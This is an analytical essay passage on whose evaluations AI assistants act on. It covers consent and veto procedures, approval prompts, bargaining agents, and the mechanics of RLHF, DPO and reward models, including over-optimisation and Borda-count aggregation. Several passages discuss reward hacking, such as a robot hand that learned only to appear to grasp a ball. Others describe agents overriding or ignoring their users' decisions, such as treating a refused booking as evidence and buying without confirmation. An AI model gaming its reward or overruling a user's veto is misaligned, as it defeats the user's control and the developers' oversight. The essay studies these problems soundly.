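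The obvious objection to giving everyone a veto is that it protects people who are already rich. Buchanan replied that he wanted compensation to find out which changes are improvements, not to freeze the distribution of wealth. People sometimes agree to become poorer, and the rich might vote for progressive taxes and social services as long as others like them paid too. He also conceded that the order of proposals affects which one people adopt. That gives whoever sets the agenda a good deal of power, and Buchanan's reply doesn't help a poor person whose only alternative to a bad offer is to stay poor.

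This position fits well with Buchanan's later argument about cost. The economist still has only her own estimate, but she uses it to decide what to propose, and other people decide whether it happens. An assistant that suggests the noon flight, and books it only if Ana agrees, works the same way. The test's weakness is that it rejects some changes that would benefit everyone. When the neighbour held out for $62.50, he turned down a change that would have suited both men at $50. Unanimous agreement is decent evidence that everyone expects to gain, but a refusal may only mean that somebody was bargaining.

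A person's choices can also be inconsistent, which makes it hard to infer her preferences from them. Ana might take the dawn flight when the app lists it first and the noon flight when it doesn't. In *What should economists do now?*, the economist Robert Sugden notes that many behavioural economists respond by trying to satisfy people's latent preferences. Following Buchanan, he objects that this lets planners make themselves the judges of what people truly want. His own criterion is whether people have opportunities for voluntary transactions, whatever they then choose, so Ana's choices don't need to be consistent. He also takes from Buchanan the idea that a person can demand liberty without giving reasons, which is close to what Groll says about Bob and his feeding tube.

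Fumagalli (2022), in *Preferences versus opportunities*, defends the use of preferences and raises three objections to Sugden's approach, about how to measure opportunities, why they are valuable, and what kind of agent they presuppose. The measurement problem is that Sugden's criterion can rank two sets of options only if one contains everything in the other. It ranks a list with the 5 a.m., noon and 6 p.m. flights above a list with only the first two, but it can't rank "5 a.m. or noon" against "noon or 6 p.m." One person's opportunities also depend on what others do with theirs, so Ana can't buy the noon seat if Mia buys it first.

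Fumagalli points out that most writers in the field think policy should improve people's welfare, and that a criterion based on the value of opportunities becomes harder to justify if it gives up on welfare as well as preferences. The agent in Sugden's account identifies with her past, present and future actions, but someone who regrets her 5 a.m. booking when the alarm goes off may not identify with her decision to make it.

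For an AI assistant, the measurement problem is the most pressing. An assistant that finds 200 flights can't usefully read them all out, and to pick a shortlist it needs some idea of what Ana would like. We can still use the criterion to condemn the travel company's trick, because the list with the 6 p.m. flight included every flight Ana saw. A simple remedy is to show her a shortlist with a way to see the rest.

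### Approval prompts and editable profiles

Many AI assistants in 2026 use a consent procedure in which they ask for approval before they spend money, send a message or delete a file. If an assistant asks Ana, "Book the noon flight for $240?", her answer decides whether the booking goes ahead. But the assistant has already decided which flight to propose, what to tell her about it, and whether to ask her.

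In the shopping experiments by Shimizu and colleagues, agents bought things when people would have wanted to confirm first. If an agent decides for itself when to ask, Ana can use her veto only when the agent guesses that she would want it. A fixed rule, such as asking before any payment over $50, removes that guess, but someone still has to choose the amount, preferably Ana.

Her "no" also has to be binding. If she turns down the $240 flight and the assistant concludes that she wants something cheaper and books the 5 a.m. one, it has treated her veto as evidence of what she wants instead of obeying it. Approvals can also become unreliable, because by the fortieth prompt of the day she may be clicking "approve" without reading. Her report then still determines what happens, but it is weak evidence of how she evaluates it.

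Some services also show users the interests they have inferred and let users correct them. Say Ana deletes "prefers early flights" from her profile. This changes the profile, but the assistant still uses the profile to estimate which flight she would like, so her correction serves as evidence for that estimate. The label may even come back after she next takes an early flight. If she can instead set a limit that the assistant has to obey, such as "never book anything before 7 a.m.", her instruction decides which flights it can book. Both settings could appear on the same screen and seem to have equal authority.

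### Agents that bargain for their owners

Krier has a more ambitious proposal. The economist Ronald Coase argued that a polluter and his neighbours could strike a deal without a regulator if bargaining took little money or effort. It usually takes a lot of both, because people have to find each other, negotiate and enforce the result. Krier thinks AI agents could do most of this work. In one of his examples, a child on your street has asthma, so your agent broadcasts a price that delivery trucks must pay to use the street, and no regulator has to estimate how much you mind diesel fumes. A truck's agent compares the price with the cost of a detour and picks a route.

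Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025), in *The Coasean Singularity?*, agree that agents make it easier to elicit preferences and enforce contracts, and so make more kinds of market feasible. They also expect new frictions, such as congestion and obscure pricing, and regard the net effect on welfare as an open empirical question.

Making bargaining easier doesn't remove the incentive to exaggerate. In Krier's example, a developer needs every homeowner's agreement to put up an ugly building. Each homeowner privately enters the lowest payment he would accept, and software combines the figures into one take-it-or-leave-it offer. Krier says homeowners do best by reporting honestly, because everyone receives the same price and inflating your own figure doesn't increase your payment.

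This seems too optimistic. If all the homeowners must agree and all receive the same amount, the price can't be lower than the highest minimum entered. Suppose three homeowners have minimums of $10,000, $20,000 and $30,000, and the developer would pay up to $120,000 in total. If they enter their true minimums, each receives $30,000, for a total of $90,000. If the third homeowner enters $38,000 instead, the total is $114,000, the deal still goes through, and he receives $8,000 more. The highest entry sets the price here, unlike in a second-price auction, where the winner's own bid never does. Krier is right that padding can make the deal fail, but the hound's neighbour took the same gamble.

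Krier suggests discouraging extreme claims with a recurring fee, set as a percentage of the price a person names. The fee would make bluffing expensive, but people who sincerely wouldn't move for any ordinary sum would also have to pay it, because it depends only on the price they name.

Whether the agent is acting on its owner's evaluation depends on where its numbers come from. If you tell it that you want $8 for every truck, it delivers your report, as the auctioneer delivered the passengers' bids. But Krier imagines agents that handle a million tiny transactions in the background, using a model of their owner that they build from conversations, settings and continuous learning. He says this model will be "never perfect". If you have never named a figure and your agent works out that you would accept $3, that figure is an imputed estimate. The truck's agent treats it as your report and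 doesn't need to estimate anything, because your agent already has.

That may still be an improvement. Your agent probably knows more about you than a planning office does. It is supposed to serve you alone, and you can correct it or switch to another. Krier relies on competition to eliminate disloyal agents, but competition works best on mistakes that customers can see. If your true price was $8, you would notice a few more trucks and a little more money, but you might never connect either with a wrong number in your agent's model. Krier admits that the hardest part is designing an agent that is mostly aligned with its user and showing that it is.

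He also leaves open whether agents should correct their owners' biases. If the endowment effect makes you ask $70 for a right you would have paid only $45 to acquire, a "debiased" agent might settle for $55, a figure you never gave. The agent would then be overruling your own report as well as filling in what you hadn't reported.

### Cases that no procedure reaches

Babies, unconscious patients and people not yet born can't report their own evaluations. Giving them a veto means giving it to a guardian, who has to estimate what is good for them or what they would have said. An unconscious patient is in a better position if she wrote instructions while she was well and they cover what has happened to her.

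People's own reports often don't decide what an AI system does, because nobody foresaw the situation. Suppose Ana chooses the noon flight over another one, tells her assistant to book it, and goes into a meeting. The airline then cancels the flight and offers her a seat from another airport, but only for the next five minutes. Her report doesn't cover this offer. The assistant could stick to her words and let the seat go, or take it because it thinks she would want it. Even doing nothing follows a default that somebody had to choose. If she had said in advance "if anything changes, do nothing", her own instruction would decide, though she might be furious to find herself stuck at the airport.

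There are also too many decisions for a person to approve each one. If an agent took 400 small steps a day on Ana's behalf and each approval took ten seconds, she would spend more than an hour a day approving them. Buchanan and Gordon Tullock faced the same problem in politics in their 1962 book *The Calculus of Consent*. The chapter *The Rule of Unanimity* considers many owners who drill into a shared pool of oil, each imposing costs on the rest. Only a rule that requires everyone's consent lets an owner expect no such costs. But the chapter *The Costs of Decision-Making* observes that bargaining uses up resources, and that if only those resources mattered, the most efficient rule would be to let one person decide everything.

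Ana can make one report cover many decisions by giving standing instructions, such as a spending limit or a ban on early flights. She can also delegate a whole class of decisions to her assistant. Her report settles whether to delegate, but when her instructions allow more than one flight, the assistant still has to estimate which one she would prefer.

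## What learning from human feedback does with people's judgements

When Ana's instructions don't decide between two flights, her assistant relies on what it learned in training about good answers. That training usually includes RLHF, which starts from real people's judgements. Those people are seldom the system's users, and by the time the assistant answers Ana, several estimates have replaced anything a person said. Starting from real judgements seems to give the assistant a better claim than Buchanan's dictator had to act on what other people think, but these two facts weaken that claim.

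*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI turned its GPT-3 language model into InstructGPT, which was better at doing what people asked. InstructGPT is long out of date, but *Preference learning in shades of gray* (Oprea and Bâra, 2026) still calls its sequence of training steps standard. OpenAI first hired people to write good answers and trained GPT-3 to imitate those answers. The steps below start from the resulting model.

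### Comparing two answers

Suppose a customer asks, "Is it worth taking a 5 a.m. flight to Lisbon to save $80?" The starting model writes two replies. Response 1 recommends the noon flight and a night's sleep. Response 2 says that it depends, and lists the points on each side. A rater reads both and marks the one she prefers. (InstructGPT's raters actually ranked between four and nine responses at a time, which gave 6 to 36 comparisons for each question.)

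The raters judge responses in place of the users. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, most of whom spoke English and lived in the United States or Southeast Asia, while most of the questions came from OpenAI's customers. The contractors had to infer what each customer wanted, and to skip a question if they really couldn't tell. A rater who marks response 1 is therefore estimating what somebody else would value, much as the hound's owner does. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that she could misread what the customer meant, and that she couldn't see where the customer would use the answer.

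The researchers also influenced the ratings with their own opinions, since they wrote the raters' instructions and settled doubtful cases in a shared chat room. They told raters to reward answers that admitted uncertainty, and suspect this is partly why InstructGPT hedged too much. When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, it replied that there was no way to predict this accurately.

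Training also relies on a rater's quick reading of a response to judge its later effects, such as how the flight works out for the customer. OpenAI at first asked raters whether each answer was potentially harmful, but dropped the question because it required too much speculation about how people would use the answers. It then asked about things raters could see in the text, such as sexual content or insults to a protected group. If the noon flight sells out while the customer is still considering the points in response 2, the training data won't show it.

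Training also discards most of the information about how strongly a rater preferred one answer. In *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, a lecture from his course on RLHF, Lambert says that some developers let raters record how much better one answer is. Anthropic's early interface, for example, had an eight-point scale with no option for a tie. But almost everyone then reduces the rating to "chosen" and "rejected" for training.

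### From comparisons to a score

The developer next trains a reward model, which takes a question and a response and returns a single number. To connect these numbers to the raters' marks, it needs a choice model. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry formula, which two statisticians published in 1952:

P(a rater prefers response 1) = exp(r₁) / (exp(r₁) + exp(r₂))

Here r₁ and r₂ are the scores of the two responses, and exp(r) is the number e, about 2.718, raised to the power r. The formula equals σ(r₁ − r₂), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)), so only the difference between the scores matters. If the scores are equal, the probability is 50%. A difference of 1 gives 73%, and a difference of 3 gives 95%.

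Fitting the reward model means adjusting it to make this quantity, the *loss*, as small as possible on average:

loss = −log σ(score of the chosen response − score of the rejected response)

Suppose 100 raters compare the two replies about Lisbon and 73 prefer response 1. If the model scores the replies equally, its average loss is 0.69. If it scores response 1 higher by 3 points, the loss rises to 0.86, because it gives a very low probability to the choice the other 27 raters made. The loss is lowest, at 0.58, when the difference is about 1, so the fitted scores reflect how the raters divided.

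Developers rarely have 100 raters compare the same pair, though. To save money, OpenAI had a single contractor judge most of its comparisons. If the only judgement of a pair favours response 1, the reward model has to infer from judgements of similar pairs that about a quarter of raters would have disagreed. So even the 73% is usually an estimate.

A score is also limited evidence of a person's evaluation. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, point out that adding the same amount to the score of every response to a question changes neither the predicted choices nor the best system to train. So if the answer Ana receives scores 4 and the answer Ben receives to a different question scores 2, we can't conclude that Ana gained more. A gap of 1 between two responses to the same question could mean that the raters firmly disagreed, or that they were all unsure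 and would each have picked the higher-scoring response about 73% of the time. The formula itself may not describe how people choose. Lambert, Gilbert and Zick (2023), in *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback*, prefer to think of a reward model as a target for training rather than an accurate representation of human values.

### Training against the score

In the last step, the system answers new questions, the reward model scores its answers, and an algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. For InstructGPT, this step used 31,000 questions that had no human labels, so the reward model was predicting what raters would have thought of answers none of them had seen.

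The algorithm tries to make the following as large as possible:

average score − β × drift from the starting model

*Drift* is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between the two systems. It is zero when the new system gives every response the same probability as the starting model, and it grows as the probabilities move apart. The penalty weight β sets how large the penalty is for a given amount of drift. Without a penalty, the system could start producing kinds of text that the reward model wasn't trained on and can't score reliably.

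This problem has an exact solution, which Rafailov and colleagues give as:

new probability of a response = starting probability × exp(score / β), rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1

Suppose the starting model was equally likely to write either response about Lisbon, and response 1 scores 1 point higher. The table shows what the best system does at three penalty weights. The last column assumes that users' preferences divide in the same way as raters' and that the system can't tell which users prefer which response.

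| Penalty weight β | Odds of response 1 | How often the system gives response 1 | Users who get the reply they prefer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 to 1 | 73% | 61% |
| 0.5 | 7.4 to 1 | 88% | 68% |
| 0.1 | 22,000 to 1 | over 99.9% | 73% |

At a weight of 1, the system gives each response as often as raters preferred it. At 0.1, it gives response 2 only about once in 22,000 replies, although 27% of raters preferred it. Even if only 60% of raters had preferred response 1, the system would still give it 98% of the time at this weight.

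If the system must give everyone the same kind of reply, always giving the more popular one pleases the most people, so this isn't a malfunction. The minority's reports counted as evidence and narrowed the gap between the scores, but the system then acted on the estimate. A user in the 27% could have got the reply she wanted if the system had asked her.

The solution also resembles the calculation in which the assistant weighed Ana's "noon" against her record of early flights. The starting model's probabilities correspond to the assistant's prior, and the scores correspond to her answer. Suppose the starting model wrote response 2 80% of the time. At a weight of 0.5, the trained system would write response 1 only 65% of the time instead of 88%. What users see therefore depends partly on how likely the model was to write each response before anyone compared them. Real training only approximates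 the solution, and there are an enormous number of possible responses instead of two.

When Ana uses the finished assistant, no rater is involved, and usually the reward model isn't either. The assistant produces its reply from her words and from numbers fixed during training. If she says "book the noon flight", it will very probably do so, because raters preferred answers that followed instructions. But this is a learned tendency, whereas the rule-bound assistant in the previous section had to book whatever she named.

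### Doing without a separate reward model

Rafailov and colleagues introduced direct preference optimisation (DPO), which lets developers skip the reward model and train the system directly on the raters' comparisons. This still produces an estimate of the raters' preferences, but within the system instead of in a separate model.

The method works by running the exact solution backwards. If a score determines how far the probability of a response should move, then the movement reveals the score:

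score = β × log(new probability / starting probability) + a constant for each question

The constant is the same for both responses to a question, so it cancels out when we subtract one response's score from the other's. Putting this difference into the Bradley-Terry loss gives a formula that contains only the system's own probabilities, and the developer can minimise it without computing a score. Training raises the probability of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one, and it adjusts them most on pairs where the system's implied scores are most wrong.

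With a penalty weight of 0.5, training raised the system's probability of giving response 1 from 50% to 88%. The implied score is 0.5 × log(0.88/0.5), or about 0.28, for response 1 and 0.5 × log(0.12/0.5), or about −0.72, for response 2. The difference is 1, which is what a separate reward model would have learned from the same raters. Anyone who has the probabilities from before and after training can therefore recover the prediction that 73% of raters prefer response 1.

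DPO avoids training the system on scores for newly written answers, since it uses only answers that somebody has compared. But the finished system still has to answer questions for which nobody has compared answers, and it does so by generalising from the comparisons people have made. Oprea and Bâra note that a separate reward model has the advantage that people can audit it independently of the system it trains.

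### When a higher score means a worse answer

A chooser whose estimates of what people want are right on average can still do badly by picking the option he rates highest, because that option is more likely than the others to be one he has overestimated. Reinforcement learning makes this worse because the system keeps searching for responses that score well. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, explains that even if a reward model is accurate on average over the comparisons in its data, training can concentrate on the responses the model overrates.

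*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) describes a simple case in which a response's score is its true quality plus random noise, and both follow bell curves with the same spread. A response that scores 4 points above the mean is then, on average, only 2 points better in true quality, and the other 2 points are noise. Training against this score would improve responses by less than the score indicates, but it wouldn't make them worse.

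To find out what happens with real reward models, the three researchers needed far more judgements than they could afford to buy from people. They used a large reward model, which they called the gold model, in place of human raters. They had it label 100,000 pairs of responses and trained smaller reward models on those labels. They then optimised a language model against the smaller models' scores and checked the results with the gold model.

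At first both scores rose. After a certain point, the smaller model's score went on rising while the gold score fell. This is *over-optimisation*. The pattern also appeared with a simpler technique called best-of-n, in which the system writes n responses and keeps the one with the highest score. If d is the square root of the drift, the gain in gold score from best-of-n fitted this formula:

gain = d × (a − b × d)

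The numbers a and b depend on the reward model. With a = 1 and b = 0.25, for example, the gain peaks when d is 2 and falls to zero when d is 4. Reinforcement learning followed a similar curve, with log d in place of the second d. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula from results for up to 1,000 responses, and it then predicted the results for up to 60,000.

The fall probably happens because training pushes the system towards responses unlike any in the reward model's data. Simple random noise can't explain it. If longer answers were usually better in the comparisons, a reward model may learn that longer is always better, and the system will then give very long answers to questions that need short ones. The researchers had seen this in other experiments.

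More comparisons and larger reward models both helped, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the reward models were barely better than guessing. The drift penalty had only the same effect on the gold score as stopping the training earlier, although the researchers warned that this might depend on their settings.

DPO and similar methods have the same problem, even though they have no separate reward model to exploit. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) used GPT-4's judgements in place of the gold model and found that the curve from reinforcement learning fitted the results well. Correcting for answer length didn't fix the problem and may have made it worse.

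In *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) proved that, in a simplified model, the improvement a developer can get from collecting more comparisons grows at most in proportion to the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. They also trained reward models on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, again with a large reward model supplying the labels. The best achievable gains followed this curve closely, even when noise had reversed about a third of the labels. For the smallest reward model, however, a plain logarithm fitted about equally well.

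Growth this slow makes it hard to perfect the estimate by collecting more data. If the gain were exactly proportional to the square root of the logarithm, a developer would need a trillion comparisons to double the gain from 1,000. The result also implies that a developer with few comparisons should allow the system to drift less. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, lists several partial remedies, including limiting drift, capping or reshaping the scores, and stopping training early. It adds that gentler training can't repair an unreliable reward model.

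All these experiments use a model in place of people, and Aouad and colleagues leave tests with human preferences to future work. The experiments measure how far a system can depart from the judgements its reward model learned from, but they can't measure how far those judgements depart from what people want. Gao and colleagues mention an earlier robot hand that learned from human feedback to look as though it was grasping a ball. The people watching approved of what they saw, so the hand would have learned the same behaviour even from a perfect prediction of their approval.

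### How well reward models predict people

InstructGPT's reward models correctly predicted a rater's choice 72.4% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. When the researchers trained on four groups of raters and tested on the fifth, accuracy fell to 69.6%.

These figures are low partly because the raters agreed with each other only 72.6% of the time. (This is how often two raters made the same choice, whereas the 73% in the Lisbon example was the size of a majority.) No single score can predict both sides of a disagreement, so disagreement among raters limits how accurate a reward model can be. If every comparison had divided the raters equally sharply, each split would have been about 84 to 16, and a perfect reward model would have matched a rater's choice 84% of the time. If the raters had been unanimous on some comparisons and evenly divided on the rest, the limit would have been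 about 73%. OpenAI's reward models may therefore have been close to the best possible, or more than ten points short of it.

Comparisons with newer models are difficult because the tests have changed. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) reports that reward models score about 20 points lower on its test than on its widely used predecessor, RewardBench. The new questions are meant to be harder, but the format has changed too. In RewardBench, a model chooses between two responses, while in most of the new test's 1,865 cases it must pick one good response out of four, according to *Beyond Rubrics* (2026). Guessing therefore scores 25% on those cases instead of 50%, which could account for some of the drop.

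Oprea and Bâra tested ten language models as reward models on an older set of human comparisons from Anthropic. All scored below 0.74 on a measure where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The best result rose to 0.84 when the researchers also gave the models four simple facts about each response: its length, its toxicity, whether it refused the request, and how similar it was to the question. Such crude features predict what raters choose, but a reward model that relies on them could easily reward the wrong thing.

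Reward models predict preferences less well where people reasonably differ. Padmakumar, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Binary*, tested a popular reward model on 150 pairs of responses. The correlation between its predictions and people's preferences, where 1 would be perfect, was 0.80 for questions with one right answer and 0.57 for questions with several acceptable answers. In one of their examples, a question about the best season of the year, a standard reward model gives an 85% chance that someone prefers "fall" to "summer". The study was small, and its measure of people's preferences was itself an estimate, based on three annotators' guesses about how ten people would divide.

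A developer could avoid some of this by fitting a reward model to Ana's ratings alone, but she would then have to supply all the data. If she needed the 2,000 comparisons that Gao and colleagues found necessary, at 30 seconds each, she would spend nearly 17 hours on them. Narrow judgements need much less data, as Shimizu and colleagues' model of shopping permissions showed. For broader tastes, it would make more sense to start with a model fitted to many people and adjust it to Ana.

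*Personalized RewardBench* (2026) tests whether reward models can take account of individual users. In each pair of responses, one follows criteria specific to a user and the other violates them. The most accurate of the leading reward models picked the right one 75.94% of the time. Since the criteria determine the right answer, a high score shows that a model can apply a description of what someone wants, but it is weaker evidence that the person would have made the same choice.

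It isn't clear that a more accurate reward model trains a better system. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that among the top models, those with higher RewardBench scores tended to give worse results after training. But Malik and colleagues and *Personalized RewardBench* both report that higher scores on their newer tests correlate with better results. Lambert calls accuracy on such tests "a proxy for a proxy", because developers use the test to judge the reward model, which they use to judge the system.

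### Feedback that no person gave

Many comparisons now come from AI models. A developer writes down what makes a response good, either as general principles or as a *rubric* (a list of marking criteria). The developer then asks a language model which of two responses fits better, and uses the answer in training as though a human rater had given it. Rafailov and colleagues described this in 2023 as a way to generate extra comparisons about safety, with a written rubric as the only human supervision. Oprea and Bâra credit Anthropic's Constitutional AI, which uses explicit principles, with reducing the need for human labels.

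In the Lisbon example, the developer might write, "Prefer the response that gives a clear recommendation." An AI judge would then choose response 1. The developer's evaluation was about answers in general and was made before anyone had asked about Lisbon, so the judge has to estimate how it applies to this case. With a rubric that says "prefer the response that best respects the user's priorities," the judge also has to estimate what those priorities are.

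Some feedback doesn't depend on an estimate of what the user would like. Lambert describes pairs of answers that developers build automatically. To teach a system to follow the instruction "respond in all lowercase", they ask for one answer with the instruction and another without it, and a short program checks which answer obeys. For a mathematics problem, they can mark a correct solution as better than an incorrect one. These methods work only where a program or an answer key can settle the matter, so they can't determine whether Ana should get more sleep.

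AI feedback can also estimate how much people disagree. Padmakumar and colleagues asked a language model for ten separate judgements on each training pair, and trained the reward model using the split among them as a measure of how contested the choice was. The correlation with people's preferences rose from 0.57 to 0.63 on questions with several good answers, but hardly changed on questions with one right answer. The improvement was modest, and it came from simulating people's disagreement instead of recording it.

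Outsiders can't easily establish how much of the feedback used to train today's leading systems comes from AI. Lambert calls the collection of preference data the most opaque part of training a modern language model, and says that companies normally keep their instructions to raters private. OpenAI publishes a description of how its models should behave, but outsiders can't easily check whether the raters' work or the finished model reflects it. People still provide some of the feedback. Lambert puts a typical contract for human data at about $500,000, and ChatGPT sometimes shows users two answers to compare. Using users as raters creates its own problems, including flattery.

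### The case for the estimate

RLHF can still be a useful way of estimating what people want. OpenAI's raters preferred the outputs of the largest InstructGPT model to those of GPT-3, which is the same size, about 85% of the time. They even preferred the outputs of an InstructGPT model less than a hundredth the size of GPT-3. New raters who had contributed nothing to the training data preferred InstructGPT about as often. The reward model had evidently learned preferences shared by people outside the group it was fitted to, although the new raters came from the same vendors.

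New judgements can also correct the estimate. If people compare answers from the current system, the developer can fit a new reward model before the old one's errors do much damage. Gao and colleagues calculated that, under some simplifying assumptions, dividing the same amount of training into several such rounds should give a better final result. A company with paying customers has good reason to keep collecting these judgements. The corrections still miss whatever people can't see when they compare the answers, such as what the flight was like.

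Estimates can also be used where asking people is impractical. For each test question, Aouad and colleagues had a system write 8,192 responses. Ana would need more than 136 hours to pick the best one herself, even at a minute each. An assistant makes similar choices about every sentence it writes, and she is unlikely to want to be consulted on them. If she dislikes the result, she can say so and get another.

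RLHF can make a system more likely to leave decisions to people. Raters found that InstructGPT followed explicit limits in an instruction more often than GPT-3 did, and a developer who wanted an assistant to ask before spending money could have raters mark it down when it didn't. This training would usually help Ana, but for a $240 flight she would be safer with a payment system that waits for her "yes" regardless of what the assistant has learned to predict about her.

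## Combining the evaluations of many people

An assistant that waits for Ana's "yes" has to satisfy only her. Suppose instead that she and her colleague Ben have to travel together, and the assistant asks each of them to rate their options from 0 to 10.

| | Noon flight | 5 a.m. flight | Not going |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 8 | 3 | 0 |
| Ben | 6 | 9 | 5 |

Assume that both are honest, and that the ratings also predict how they would gamble. Ben, for example, thinks the noon flight is exactly as good as a lottery with a 25% chance of the 5 a.m. flight and a 75% chance of not going. The assistant could hardly learn more about Ben from his choices, but this information still doesn't determine which flight to book.

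The noon flight has the higher total, 14 to 12. But adding the ratings assumes that one of Ben's points is worth the same as one of Ana's, and neither of them said that. If Ben had written 12, 18 and 10 instead, he would make the same choices between gambles. Ana gains 5 of her points from the noon flight and Ben loses 3 of his, so the 5 a.m. flight is better overall if one of his points is worth more than about 1.67 of hers. Somebody has to set that exchange rate, which is an interpersonal comparison.

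### Choosing a common unit

There are several standard ways to put people on a common scale, and they disagree about Ana and Ben.

| Rule | Gains that it treats as equal | Noon | 5 a.m. |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add the ratings | One point on each person's scale | 14 | 12 |
| Stretch each person's ratings to run from 0 to 1, then add | The whole distance from a person's worst option to their best | 1.25 | 1.375 |
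| Multiply the two people's gains over not going | The same percentage increase in that gain | 8 | 12 |

In *Interpersonally Comparable Utility*, Caradonna and Raines (2026) study when a planner can justify treating people's utilities as amounts of the same thing. They look for a change that adds the same amount to everybody's utility, wherever each person starts. In the simplest models, an extra dollar does this. For preferences over gambles, they show that each of the three rules in the table adds up people's utilities in a common unit, and that the rules differ only in which unit they use. If people's preferences are varied enough, every valid total comes from one of these rules or a simple combination of them.

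That narrows the choice considerably, but when several units fit, someone still has to choose one, and Caradonna and Raines say this takes further economic or moral considerations. They don't claim that a shared unit measures what people feel.

The way each person's priorities are scaled can affect the result of combining them. *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (2026) represents a person's priorities as a list of weights. Doubling all the weights changes none of the person's choices, so the method rescales them to make either the weights or their squares add up to 1. For one person, the two versions are equivalent. But suppose someone averaged the weights of a person who cares about a single factor and a person who cares equally about two. The second person's weights would be 0.5 and 0.5 if the weights add up to 1, but 0.71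 and 0.71 if their squares do, so the squared version would give that person more influence on the average.

### Imagining oneself as someone else

The economist Lionel Robbins made the problem famous. In *An Essay on the Nature and Significance of Economic Science* (1932), he argued that a man's choices show how he ranks things for himself, but that nothing we can observe shows how his satisfaction compares with another man's. Even a blood test would measure only their blood, not their satisfaction. Robbins was objecting to economists who argued that moving a pound from a rich man to a poor one raises total satisfaction because the poor man needs it more. In 1938 he told the story of a Brahmin who claimed to be ten times as capable of happiness as an untouchable. Robbins had no sympathy with the Brahmin, but he saw no way to prove him wrong.

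Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem, published in 1951, concerns rules that turn individual rankings of three or more options into a group ranking, without comparing how much people care. No such rule can always respect unanimous preferences, rank each pair of options using only people's rankings of that pair, and avoid making one person a dictator. Arrow later considered *extended sympathy*, which means judging, for example, that it would be better to be Ben on the noon flight than Ana on the 5 a.m. one. Such judgements can identify who is worse off, but they don't show whether Ana gains more than Ben loses. Arrow was also uneasy about extended sympathy because it seemed to him to deny something about people's individuality.

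John Harsanyi defended fuller comparisons in 1955. He said we make them by imagining ourselves in another person's position with that person's tastes, not our own. He answered the objection that we can't see into other minds by arguing that if two people behave alike in every relevant way, we have no reason to suppose a hidden difference between them. Where they behave differently, we can look for causes in their upbringing or biology. He therefore thought that interpersonal comparisons were judgements of fact, and that well-informed observers would make the same ones.

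Harsanyi also proved a theorem that AI researchers now cite. If individuals and the group all choose consistently between gambles, and the group is indifferent whenever every individual is, then the group must be maximising a weighted sum of individual utilities. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) uses the theorem to justify such sums. *The Sign Estimator* (2025) adds the condition that the group treats people symmetrically, and takes average utility as its target. But the theorem doesn't establish how to compare Ana's utility with Ben's. Doubling Ben's numbers and halving his weight leaves the sum unchanged, so treating the two of them symmetrically is meaningful only if their utilities are measured in the same unit.

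Harsanyi's comparison seems to be an imputed estimate. Ben ranked the flights himself, but the assistant or its designer judged, by imagining being Ben, that his 3 points matter less than Ana's 5.

Imagining oneself with another person's tastes also doesn't supply a standpoint from which to compare the two lives. Suppose Ana pictures herself with Ben's love of early mornings and asks whether that life is better than her own. Judging by her own tastes would be unfair to Ben's life, and judging by his would be unfair to hers, so she needs a third standpoint that neither of them reported.

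The legal scholar Matthew Adler accepts much of Harsanyi's approach but sees a related limit. In *Extended Preferences and Interpersonal Comparisons* (2014), he points out that other people have features an observer couldn't possibly have, so she can't fully imagine being them. He proposes that she instead rank lives out of sympathy, meaning concern for the person who lives them. She then doesn't need to imagine being that person, but the ranking is still hers. Adler also doesn't expect all observers to agree. In his earlier book *Well-Being and Fair Distribution*, one life counts as better than another only if all the admissible rankings rank it higher, which leaves some comparisons open.

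Such estimates can still be useful. If Ben has a fever and Ana is only grumpy in the mornings, almost everyone would agree that Ben has more at stake. Ana and Ben could also make the comparison themselves. If both say that Ben minds more, the assistant can act on that without forming its own opinion. If they disagree, somebody still has to decide how to combine their comparisons.

### How a reward model counts votes

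Developers who train a single reward model on many people's judgements rarely choose explicitly how to weigh one person's judgements against another's, but the fitting procedure still combines them in a particular way. Suppose that 60% of raters prefer response A to B and B to C, and the other 40% prefer B to C and C to A. The table shows how often each response wins.

| | Against A | Against B | Against C | Total wins |
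|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 1.2 |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 1.4 |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 0.4 |

Raters prefer A to both B and C, by 60% to 40% in each case. But if a developer fits a Bradley-Terry model to equal numbers of comparisons for each pair, B gets the highest score. With C's score set at 0, A's is about 1.24 and B's about 1.55. The model predicts that 58% of raters prefer B to A, although only 40% do.

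The fitting procedure raises a response's score when the model predicts fewer wins than the response actually had, and lowers it when the model predicts too many. It stops adjusting the scores when the predicted and actual totals match for every response. Because a higher score means a better predicted chance of beating any opponent, the scores rank the responses in the same order as their total wins. Ranking options by total wins is a voting rule called the *Borda count*.

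*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves that when raters differ in ways that the reward model's inputs don't capture, and the model can give each response any score, the scores fitted in RLHF rank responses by Borda count. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) traces the underlying mathematics to a 1929 paper on tournament results. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) shows that DPO produces the same ranking, so skipping the reward model doesn't avoid it.

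Training then magnifies the gap. If the penalty weight is 0.1 and the starting model was equally likely to write any of the three, the trained system gives B about 95% of the time, even though most raters prefer A.

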